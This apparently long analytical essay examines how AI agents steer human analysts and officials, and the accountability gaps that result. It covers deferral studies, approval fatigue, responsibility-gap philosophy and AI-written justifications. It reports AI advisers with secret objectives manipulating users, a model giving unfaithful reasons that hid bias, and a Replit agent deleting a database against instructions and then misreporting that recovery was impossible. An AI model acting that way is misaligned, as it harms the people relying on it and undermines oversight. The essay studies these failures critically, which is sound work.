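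The agent may also have improved their work. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese press report, compares them with people who worked without AI. Of the analyses done without AI, 55% had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with the agent, and the median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. But only 11 people worked without AI, so 55% means six of them, and all 11 had chosen to work that way. People who turn down an AI agent may differ from people who accept one in skill or in familiarity with the tools, and the coin flips don't correct for that. The difference is still large, and if half of it is real, the cooperative would be better off with an analyst who lets the agent pick the measure of yield than with one who picks it independently and then gets the code wrong.

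People can be answerable for acting on an argument they didn't invent, and they take reasons from colleagues and textbooks all the time. But when a board member asks the analyst "Why yield per hectare?", the question usually means "Why that and not yield per cost?" The analyst can make a good case for yield per hectare, but in most instances would have made a good case for yield per cost, just as sincerely, if the agent had preferred it. The agent's preference decided between them, and an analyst who doesn't realise this can't tell the board, however honest the answer or careful the questioning.

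Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. The difference matters when the board asks for a reason. An analyst who weighed the agent's argument and accepted it can give a reason of their own, while one who didn't care and found the argument afterwards in the record of the conversation can only repeat it. The 60% who switched sides suggest some persuasion, though people also give way to avoid an argument. The 39% of decisions in which the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives look more like indifference. Even the persuaded had usually heard only one side, since the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

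The benefits officer is in the same position whenever a claimant's file supports either outcome. If the AI recommends refusal, she reads a fair argument for refusal. She might have found a fair argument for approval equally convincing, but the letter doesn't include one.

### How far the result reaches

Fifty people is a small sample, and the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 had started. Registration guards against choosing whichever analysis gives the best result, so the delay weakens the borderline findings on the recommendation. The delay can hardly account for an effect of 72 points. All 50 worked on one task with synthetic data, and just under a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. None of the 50 had a stake in the cooperative. An analyst who had worked there for ten years would probably have started with firmer opinions about yield.

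The trial didn't include a human adviser, so it can't show that AI agents have more influence than people do. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, the tendency, described by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, for judgements to stay close to the first figure mentioned. A confident colleague who spoke first and knew the software might have had nearly as much influence as the agent, but few analysts have such a colleague with them at every step of every project.

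The agents in the trial were instructed to take a side, but ordinary agents seem to have preferences too. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers with different descriptions of what the numbers represented. In all three subject areas, the agents reached a positive conclusion most often when the description fitted beliefs measured in them beforehand. An uninstructed agent might argue less persistently than the ones in the trial, so 86% may be too high for everyday work. But it might instead build its preferred method into the code without any argument, and the analyst would then have to notice that there was a choice at all.

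Human analysts have their own leanings. In one exercise, 73 teams analysed the same data on immigration and support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A later reanalysis found that the researchers' prior beliefs about immigration were a major cause of the variation. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) repeated the task with two AI agents and told them to hold an anti-immigration belief, but their average estimates barely changed. An agent may thus be less partisan than the person it works for, at least when it is told to hold a general belief rather than to favour a particular option.

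With 73 teams, however, the disagreement showed readers how much the results depended on the analyst. Herdagdelen and colleagues warn that if many teams use one model with the same default preferences, their agreement could look like independent confirmation. It is uncertain how common this will be. In the immigration exercise, the two agents varied their methods at least as much as the human teams did, which is very different from choosing the same five options in 91% of runs.

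### What expertise protects against

In the trial, neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence on the analysts, although with 50 people only a large difference would have shown up.

A smaller study from the same month, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), points the other way. Twenty professionals with varying knowledge of data science thought aloud while they used one agent on a hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less.

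The two results are compatible if expertise helps people recognise errors. Iqbal's test included invalid solutions for experts to catch, whereas both options in the trial were valid. An older experiment with house prices fits this reading. According to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, researchers altered the asking prices on property listings and had estate agents and undergraduates value the homes. The asking prices swayed the estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as much as they swayed the students. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, but most of the estate agents insisted that they had gone by the property and the neighbourhood.

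Expertise doesn't always protect people from errors either. In another study that The Transmitter describes, 50 specialists read mammograms with and without computer assistance, and the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they had the assistance.

Members of the public are easily swayed when an AI is trying to mislead them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which AI advisers helped 233 people with everyday choices, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a friend. Each choice had one best option and three worse ones. Advisers with a secret objective to promote a worse option multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% of people still called these advisers helpful,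 compared with 98% for a neutral one. Anthropic's trial is in one respect more troubling for the forecast about work, because its agents deceived nobody about the data and its participants were professionals.

### What approving does to the person who approves

The analysts still had their skills when they deferred, since an hour is too short to lose them. Over months and years, those skills may decline too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI wears down the capacities a person needs to supervise it.

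Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the task and the less the operator knows about what is going on. The system then hands over control when something unusual happens, which is when the operator most needs that practice and knowledge. People who use AI agents have to pursue their own goals and supervise the agent at the same time. Many agents stop to request permission as they work, and after enough requests people stop looking closely at what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so people rely on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed that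 code was correct because it passed its tests.

A benefits officer could go through the same stages. She checks her first few AI-drafted letters against the medical records. By the two-hundredth, she has found three errors, all trivial, and she reads only the letter. After two years she has become slower at interpreting scans, so checking takes more effort and she does it less. Her replacement, who has never decided a claim without an AI draft, may not learn to interpret scans at all. Mitchell and colleagues find this last case especially worrying, because people who start out with AI may never acquire the knowledge they would need to step in. They also say that careless approvals can affect later AI systems, because developers train those systems on human feedback.

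Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, short experiments or users' own reports. Evidence from workplaces is beginning to appear. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports early studies in which reliance on AI tools reduced the abilities of physicians and software engineers. The article also cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills, though the survey did not measure whether they had lost any.

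### When explanations help

Some research on overreliance is more hopeful. Earlier experiments had mostly found that people accept wrong answers from an AI just as often when it explains them. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that this isn't inevitable, because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. The amount of money at stake also affected overreliance. If this is right, careless approval is partly a reasonable response to the effort of checking, which a workplace can reduce.

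An officer can check some parts of a benefits letter as she would check a route through a maze, which either reaches the exit or hits a wall. For example, she could quickly check a claim about what page 12 of the file contains. She can't check in the same way whether a borderline case deserves a strict or a generous reading. When both readings are defensible, there is no error for an explanation to expose, and in Anthropic's trial, explanations were a main way the agent exerted influence.

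People also need to understand their work if they are to answer for it. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomised trial with 52 developers, those who had AI assistance scored lower on comprehension afterwards. The exception was developers who used the AI for explanations and didn't delegate the work to it. They had chosen how to use it, so they may simply have cared more about understanding the code. Still, this suggests that the same tool can leave some workers able to explain the product and others unable to.

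Having to defend a decision might encourage the better use of AI. *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a theoretical model from the Academy of Management Review, which proposes that managers who use AI as a shortcut under time pressure gradually weaken their judgement, while those who must explain and defend their decisions may strengthen it. The model still needs testing, and the trial with the farming cooperative gives a reason to doubt it. The analysts in that trial also had to justify their choices, but most of them used arguments that the agent had already supplied, and defending a decision exercises a person's judgement only if they have to work out the defence themselves.

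## What is an accountability gap, and do such gaps exist?

An accountability gap is a case in which someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody properly can. This may happen when an AI's preference settles a decision and the person who signs off on it doesn't know this. Philosophers usually call such cases "responsibility gaps". They have argued about them for more than 20 years, and some deny that they ever occur.

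### Machines that nobody controls

The debate began with Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from how people normally divide responsibility for machines. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, and anyone who uses it as specified takes responsibility for the results. If a man burns his house down with an ordinary candle, he is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

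Matthias thought that machines which learn from experience upset this arrangement. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower keep adjusting themselves to the flow of passengers. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the meeting he misses costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. The argument has three premises:

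1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over its behaviour.
2. Machines that learn sometimes behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users can predict or control.
3. Nobody else, including the machine, can be responsible in their place.

It follows that nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause. Matthias didn't expect society to give them up, so he thought morality and law would have to change.

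Matthias didn't think that human reviewers could close the gap. He argued that in a growing number of situations an expert can't supervise the machine, because it has better information, works too fast or would cost too much to supervise. For example, an expert could verify each diagnosis made by software that detects lung cancer from microscope images, and take responsibility for it, but people would use the software where no expert was available. He wrote that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. The forecast that human work will move to steering and accountability assumes instead that organisations will want both the machine and the expert. Matthias's argument therefore applies to the benefits officer only if she lacks knowledge and control even though she reviews each case. The evidence on deferral and approval fatigue suggests that this will often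 happen.

One of Matthias's footnotes shows where the argument is weakest. The makers of a learning machine know how often it is likely to go wrong, but Matthias set this knowledge aside because a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors. Yet people are responsible for many harms that they could foresee only as a risk. A cook who leaves chicken out overnight is responsible if a customer falls ill, even though the cook couldn't predict which one.

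Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, tried to rule out this reply with a case in which the machine makes a deliberate choice. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft's AI has recognised that they are surrendering. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should face trial when an AI does it.

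The programmers have a defence if they warned the army that the weapon might choose the wrong targets. A more fundamental defence is that a machine that learns and decides for itself may do things they neither intended nor predicted. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is a better candidate for blame, because an officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk of stray shells. Sparrow thought this was enough to hold the officer responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but he found it unfair to punish an officer for the decisions of a weapon that really chooses its own targets. He ruled out the machine because only something that can suffer can be punished. He suggested that child soldiers pose a similar problem, because they are too independent for their commanders to fully control but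 too immature to be held responsible.

Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths. Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve the problem, since it already distributes responsibility among many people.

Sparrow's main case requires a machine with a will of its own, and he accepted that the weapons of his day were more like artillery. He also described a case much closer to office work, in which a fighter pilot decides whether to fire at on-screen icons that an AI has labelled as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but it depends almost entirely on the label. The benefits officer makes the final decision in the same sense when she signs a refusal based on the AI's letter.

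### Four gaps in one benefits office

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people have used the term "responsibility gap" for at least four problems. These have different causes, and some can arise with systems that don't learn. All four could occur in the warehouse worker's case. Suppose the refusal was a mistake, because he can't do seated work, and the AI recommended refusal because he had missed hospital appointments.

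There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame for the mistake. The officer followed the procedure and saw no sign of a problem. The developers didn't know that their system would count missed appointments against people, and the agency's managers had seen tests in which it made fewer errors than their staff. Each of them contributed to the refusal, and each has a fair excuse. Large organisations produced cases like this long before AI, and political scientists call this the "problem of many hands". AI increases the number of people involved and makes the outcome harder for any of them to foresee.

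A moral accountability gap opens when people lose the ability to explain their actions to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because an AI system produced it. Similarly, the officer can repeat the letter to the warehouse worker but can't tell him what led to the recommendation. She fails to meet a duty close to answerability.

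The public accountability gap concerns accountability in Bovens's sense, between officials and the forums that judge them. Benefits officers used to have considerable discretion, but digital systems have moved much of it to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data. Many of these people work for private companies. Virginia Eubanks's 2018 book *Automating Inequality* describes contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain failures in some American states' benefits systems. An appeal tribunal can summon a benefits officer but may have no way to question the contractor's staff who chose the training data.

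The active responsibility gap arises before any harm. Somebody should have checked whether missed appointments were influencing the recommendations, but the developers thought this was the agency's job, and the agency assumed the developers had done it. People may also know their duty but be unable to carry it out, like an officer who has only two minutes to check each letter against the full file.

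Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the agency pays the man his two years of arrears, it has met its liability, but he still doesn't know why he lost his benefit. The system will also treat the next person who misses an appointment the same way. This is why Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on liability rules alone.

### When the wrong person takes the blame

People who suffer a serious harm usually want somebody to blame, and they may find somebody whether or not anyone deserves it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The operator protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the people inside.

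A standard example is a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018. An Uber test car in automated mode, with a safety operator on board, hit and killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed to identify her correctly. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This isn't a pure case of an accountability gap, because the operator had been looking at her phone and could probably have prevented the death. She deserved some blame, but she received nearly all of it, even though federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency, the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention to an automated system that usually works.

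A crumple zone is the opposite of a gap, because someone without enough control is blamed, whereas in a gap nobody is. The two can still occur together, as Sparrow saw in the military case. He thought armies would either leave victims with nobody to hold responsible or punish an officer for something beyond the officer's control. Remedies for one failure can also cause the other. If an agency prints a junior clerk's name on every refusal, somebody will have to answer for each one, but it will probably be the wrong person.

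Some definitions don't distinguish the two. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, describe a responsibility gap as a mismatch between assigned responsibility and actual control. The clerk with two minutes per file fits that description as well as any case in which nobody is responsible. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the existing concept is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

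### The case against gaps

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts responses to Matthias into three groups. Some philosophers doubt that gaps exist, others agree that they exist but see little reason for concern, and the rest are concerned.

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer (2017) belong to the first group. They think everyday ideas about responsibility can already deal with unpredictable machines. Someone who knowingly uses a risky machine is responsible for taking that risk. How much blame they deserve depends on how reasonable the risk was, and if it was entirely reasonable, they deserve none. This mainly challenges Matthias's second premise, because it means that makers and users often have the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, even if they can't foresee the particular accident.

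This largely succeeds as an argument about culpability. The benefits agency knew that its system would wrongly refuse some people and chose to use it anyway. If it saved money by skipping tests or making appeals difficult, its managers deserve blame, even though none of them had heard of the warehouse worker. The argument is weaker where many people each made a small, excusable mistake. The harm to the worker may then seem to call for more blame than any of them deserves, and this feeling isn't obviously confused.

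Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If people can trace a harm back to a responsible human, there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target either, the demand to hold someone responsible is a mistake, and there is still no gap, just as there is none after a lightning strike. Tigard can thus accept all three of Matthias's premises and still deny that anything is missing. He also suggests that some kinds of responsibility might suit some machines, which would put the third premise in doubt.

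Tigard is right that harm alone doesn't prove that somebody should take the blame. But some demands are legitimate even when nobody can meet them. A public agency owes the warehouse worker the reasons for its decision. If it has organised its work so that nobody can give them, he is still entitled to ask, unlike the victim of a lightning strike. The dilemma is therefore much stronger against culpability gaps than against gaps in moral or public accountability.

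In 2022, Peter Königs challenged those who believe in accountability gaps to say more precisely when the gaps occur and to explain why anyone should worry about them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had already argued in detail against worrying, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss their argument. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller think it can also accept AI failures that are nobody's fault, provided engineers make the risk as low as technically feasible and no group bears an unfair share of it.

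Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers and courts have for bridges. They also don't want engineers to settle it alone, noting that courts have become less willing to let doctors' professional opinion define medical negligence. For a benefits system, the public might reasonably ask how many wrongful refusals are tolerable, before a contractor decides this for them.

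The two sides may also mean different things by responsibility. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. Philosophers who see these attitudes as central to responsibility will take the warehouse worker's resentment seriously even if it has no obvious target. Those who think people deserve resentment only if they first meet certain conditions will find it easier to tell the worker that his anger is misplaced.

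At most, these objections show that AI creates few new culpability gaps, since the people who choose to use a risky system can usually answer for that choice. Gaps in explanation are easier to establish, because one exists whenever someone is owed reasons that nobody in the organisation knows.

### Volunteering to answer

Perhaps someone could close a gap by agreeing to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a military officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever the autonomous weapons do, in return for the prestige of a high post. They grant that the officer may have no other connection to the harm, but they reject Matthias's first premise because they think a prior agreement can take the place of knowledge and control.

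Maximilian Kiener objected to this in 2022. He doubted that people can make themselves deserve blame and punishment by agreeing to them, but thought they can make themselves answerable, even after the harm has happened. The director of the benefits agency could tell the warehouse worker, "This is mine to answer for," without having known anything about his claim, and would then owe him an account of what went wrong. Trystan Goetze argued the same year that designers are "morally entangled" with the systems they build and ought to take responsibility for the damage even if they were not at fault, much as a parent pays for a window that a child has broken.

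Kiener's version is the most convincing of these, but it works only if the volunteer can do what answering requires. The director can order an investigation, obtain the contractor's records and change the system. A clerk who says the same words can do none of this, and would probably lose the job for refusing to say them. The prestige in Champagne and Tonkens's bargain also matters, because it gives the officer something in return. Without it, the officer would only be agreeing to be a crumple zone. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, favour "shared responsibilization" for medical AI. This could relieve the clerk, provided some of those who share the responsibility have power over the system.

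Danaher questions the assumption that every gap is bad. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody. A doctor who can save only one of two patients will fail the other, whatever the reasons for choosing. People cope with such choices by denying that they are tragic, by passing them to somebody else, or by making them and living with the distress. Each response has drawbacks, and passing the choice on burdens another person. Giving it to a machine instead would spare that person, and Danaher thinks this is sometimes a good enough reason to accept that nobody is responsible for the choice.

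He claims this only for some choices, and the decision about the warehouse worker isn't one of them. Refusing a man who qualifies under the rules is an error, and nobody faced a conflict between duties. An agency with a fixed budget faces such a conflict when it decides how strictly to read the rules, because a generous reading for some claimants leaves less money for others. But that decision is part of steering. If officials hand it to a machine to spare themselves the distress, they give up the work that people are forecast to keep, and they still have to answer for handing it over.

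### The Accountability Horizon

So far, the gaps that survive these objections come from the way organisations arrange their work, which they could change. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that beyond a certain level of AI autonomy no arrangement can succeed. They imagine dividing responsibility for an outcome into shares among the people and AI systems involved. Write r for one participant's share and f for that participant's foresight, meaning the probability they could give the outcome from what they knew and what they did. Tibebu and Shemtaga set four conditions, or axioms, for a legitimate division:

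1. **Attributability:** only participants whose actions affected the outcome have a share.
2. **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than their foresight, so r ≤ f.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant's share reaches some fixed minimum above zero.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

The theorem covers feedback loops, in which people and AI systems respond to one another. An AI's autonomy, a, is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how much of its behaviour comes from its own policy instead of its supervisor's wishes, and how independent its beliefs are from the supervisor's. If a loop contains several AI systems, a is the lowest of their scores. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its joint results with a probability above 1 − a. With n participants, the shares can therefore add up to at most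 n(1 − a). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if a is greater than 1 − 1/n. They call this threshold the Accountability Horizon.

The smallest loop has two participants, such as an officer and an AI that revise a decision in response to each other's changes. The threshold is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. If the AI scores 0.8 for independent behaviour and 0.75 for independent beliefs, its autonomy, a, is 0.6, and neither participant can have more than 0.4 of the responsibility. Together they can take at most 0.8, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. In a larger example, Tibebu and Shemtaga describe traders and trading agents whose smallest loop has three participants, with a threshold of about 0.667. The agents' autonomy starts just below that, at 0.621. Raising it to 0.7 leaves 0.1 of the responsibility unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that audits and explanations don't help unless they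 also reduce the AI's autonomy.

The proof has a serious flaw. If the officer and the AI can produce only two outcomes, a correct decision or a wrong one, the officer's probabilities for the two must add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The theorem caps both at 0.4, which is impossible. The cap doesn't account for how common an outcome is. An officer who knows nothing about the AI's reasoning, but knows that it approves nine claims in ten, can foresee an approval with a probability of 0.9. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes this base rate, but the final bound omits it. Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested their result on 3,000 computer-generated groups and found no exceptions. They say these tests only confirm that the model is consistent with itself, and they calculated the leftover responsibility from the same formula.

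The axioms do conflict, but for a simpler reason that has nothing to do with AI. Suppose two human officers decide a claim together, and such decisions are wrong 2% of the time. If neither has a special reason to doubt the decision, each can foresee a mistake with a probability of 2%. Under the foreseeability axiom, they can bear at most 4% of the responsibility between them, so nobody bears at least 96% of it. The same would be true of almost any rare accident.

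No court requires foreseeability in that form. A drunk driver is unlikely to kill anyone on a particular journey, but a court will still hold the driver fully responsible for a death. Judges generally ask whether a reasonable person would have guarded against that kind of harm, not whether it was likely. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite legal writing on proportional liability to support their axiom, but proportional liability concerns the probability, judged after the event, that the defendant caused the harm.

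Completeness is also stricter than the law, because courts leave some losses with the victim when nobody was at fault. When two defendants together cause a harm that can't be divided, a court may hold each of them liable for all of it, so their shares add up to 2 from the victim's point of view. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this doctrine as support for completeness, although it doesn't fit a model in which shares must total 1. They also allow AI systems to hold shares, so a division could satisfy all four axioms and still leave the warehouse worker with a claim against software. They do accept that the impossibility could disappear if groups held the responsibility instead of individuals.

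The theorem doesn't apply to one-way review, in which people check an AI's output and the AI doesn't adapt to their response within the same decision. In one of the paper's examples, 20 elected officials and staff review the work of four AI systems, and Tibebu and Shemtaga consider this arrangement governable however autonomous the systems become. The theorem also doesn't apply to the benefits officer who reads a finished letter and signs it. But approval fatigue sets in under arrangements like hers, and a formula for dividing responsibility can't show whether she has read the file.

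An employer would want different axioms for different purposes. Before dismissing the officer, a fair employer would need to show that she contributed to the mistake and could have foreseen that kind of mistake. It wouldn't need completeness, since it might find that nobody deserved dismissal. To compensate the warehouse worker, it would need to cover his whole loss, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Answerability doesn't need to be divided, because a tribunal can demand a full account from the officer, her manager and the contractor, and none of them owes it less because the others were also asked.

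## Does a convincing explanation close an accountability gap or hide it?

The tribunal can demand a full account from the benefits officer, but she can't give one if she doesn't know why the AI recommended refusal. One remedy is to build systems that explain their recommendations, which several philosophers think would let her take responsibility properly. Critics reply that a fluent explanation could satisfy everyone who asks while the real cause of the recommendation stays unknown.

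### The case for explanations

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the most detailed version of the hopeful argument. Like Matthias, Baum, Mantel and colleagues hold that people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Whether they are in that position depends on how the action is described. If someone turns on a light and, by a freak accident, electrocutes a neighbour, they are responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution.

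Their main example is Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects an applicant called April because an accredited hiring system recommended it. The system marked her down for being a Black woman, but Herbert has good reason to believe it has no such bias. He knows he is rejecting April, but he can't know he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for the discrimination. He could be responsible if the system showed him what had counted against her. Even indirect evidence might be enough. If he learned that April's university, hobbies and postcode had weighed heavily, he should wonder whether the system was picking out Black applicants.

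An explanation would also help Herbert if he had put April in his top three and the system left her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Unless Herbert can tell which, whatever he decides will be arbitrary. An explanation would let him weigh the system's reasons against his own, and others could then fairly blame him if he decided badly. Baum and colleagues add that the prospect of blame would encourage him to be careful. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) argues that people who use AI need explanations because they must be able to answer to those affected.

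The argument works if the explanation is faithful. Baum and colleagues accept that explanations don't guarantee the necessary knowledge, but an unfaithful one can also mislead. Suppose the system rejects April because of her race and writes that she has too little management experience. With no explanation, Herbert at least knew that he didn't know the system's reason, and people could blame him for going ahead anyway. Now he has a specific reason to think the rejection was fair. Claude Sonnet 4 came close to this with the paired loan applications, where it discussed debt and never mentioned religion.

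*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a justification, which shows that conduct wasn't at fault, from an excuse, which admits fault but blocks blame. A convincing letter can give Herbert both. He can first use it to argue that he was right to reject April. If the truth comes out, he can say the letter would have convinced any reasonable manager.

### Does the real cause matter?

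Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that people affected by AI decisions need a justification, whatever caused the decision. In their account, an explanation gives motivating reasons, which move someone to act, while a justification gives normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. They think the usual tools for explaining AI are meant to identify motivating reasons but can't. These tools fit a simple model to a complex one around a single case, and the simple model's reasons may not be the complex model's.

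They compare the justification of AI decisions to an appeal in an American federal court. Appeal judges look for legal errors in the reasons the trial judge gave, but they don't investigate whether the trial judge, as a former prosecutor, tends to favour the police. A benefits tribunal could treat the AI's letter the same way.

This is reasonable where the rules allow only one answer. If the warehouse worker didn't qualify, he would have lost his benefit however the AI reached its recommendation, and his missed appointments made no difference. The comparison fails when the file supports either outcome. Every sentence of the letter can then be true while the outcome depends on something that nobody at the agency would defend. Employers are in the same position with applicants like April, since they can usually find a respectable reason to prefer someone else. Babic and colleagues note that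 evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court, so they agree that what caused a decision sometimes matters.

They also suggest judging an AI by its patterns of outcomes as well as its process, rather than by the letters it writes. In one example, an algorithm ranks 50 young, healthy Black patients below 50 older white patients in poor health for kidney transplants, and they find it hard to see how anyone could justify this to the patient in 57th place. The same method might show that the benefits agency refuses people who miss appointments far more often than similar people who don't. They want people to do the justifying, because they doubt that machines can settle conflicts between values, so an agency that lets the AI write its letters has automated the part they would reserve for people.

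### Why good reasons used to count as evidence

Babic and colleagues know that officials can make up false justifications, but still want them to give reasons, partly because this commits them to something that others can attack, and partly because it gives them a moment to stop and think. Both benefits depended on the work of writing the reasons. An officer with a weak case had to search the file for support, deal with the awkward facts and write a page that a sceptical reader would accept. If she couldn't, she had to change the decision or send a visibly poor letter. Good reasons were harder to write for bad decisions, so a tribunal could treat the quality of the reasons as evidence about the decision, even if it knew that officers sometimes rationalised.

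An invented example shows how AI can weaken that evidence. Suppose 70% of an agency's decisions are sound. Officers write their own letters, and they give good reasons for 90% of the sound decisions and 30% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, 630 sound ones and 90 unsound ones come with good reasons. Since 630 of those 720 decisions are sound, reading a letter with good reasons should raise the tribunal's confidence that the decision is sound from 70% to 87.5%.

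Now suppose an AI writes the letters and gives good reasons for 95% of the sound decisions and 90% of the unsound ones. The letters are better on average, but 665 of the good ones are for sound decisions and 270 are for unsound ones, so a good letter raises the tribunal's confidence that a decision is sound only to about 71%.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of decisions that are sound, and *s* and *u* are the shares of sound and unsound decisions that come with good reasons, then

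confidence after good reasons = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

The letter's value as evidence depends on the ratio of *s* to *u*, which falls from 3 to about 1.06 in the example. If it fell to 1, the tribunal could learn nothing from the letter about whether the decision was sound.

| Invented case | Good reasons, sound decisions | Good reasons, unsound decisions | Confidence after good reasons | Confidence after poor reasons |
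|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers write the letters | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 25% |
| AI writes the letters | 95% | 90% | 71% | 54% |
| AI writes them and someone checks the facts | 90% | 40% | 84% | 28% |

Poor letters used to be useful too, because they might alert somebody to an unsound decision. When officers wrote the letters, 210 of the 300 unsound decisions came with poor reasons, compared with only 30 with AI.

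The tribunal also has to know that the rates have changed. If it keeps reading letters as it always has, it will be 87.5% confident in decisions that are sound 71% of the time. It would do better to ignore the letters and assume 70%.

The example assumes that AI changes the letters but not the decisions. If AI also raised the share of sound decisions to 90%, a good letter would belong to a sound decision about 90.5% of the time, which is better than when officers did everything. But the letter would add only half a percentage point to that confidence, and the rest would come from the system's record. Such records are hard to establish for some decisions. An employer, for instance, seldom finds out how rejected applicants would have done.

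The 90% is also a guess. Henselmans and colleagues found that AI models could usually defend their verdicts on dilemmas with no clearly right answer, which suggests that good arguments have become easy to produce. But they didn't test how well models defend plainly wrong decisions, which might be harder to defend because the facts contradict them.

Most importantly, the example assumes that the tribunal has only the letter to go on. If it can check the facts, a bad decision again becomes harder to defend, as in the last row of the table. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a case in which checking worked. An AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it not to touch the data. When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent wrote that restoring an earlier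 version wouldn't work. He would have lost the database if he had accepted that explanation, but he tried anyway and recovered everything by hand.

A tribunal can check a letter's statement about what a medical record contains, and another AI system could help it do so cheaply. But the tribunal can't catch a relevant fact that the letter omits unless it reads the whole file. Checking a letter also doesn't take less work just because writing it does. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that another AI output may cost very little, whereas real accountability generally takes attention to the particular case. If an agency sends ten times as many letters with the same reviewers, they can give each letter only a tenth of the attention.

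### Explaining decisions that a system made

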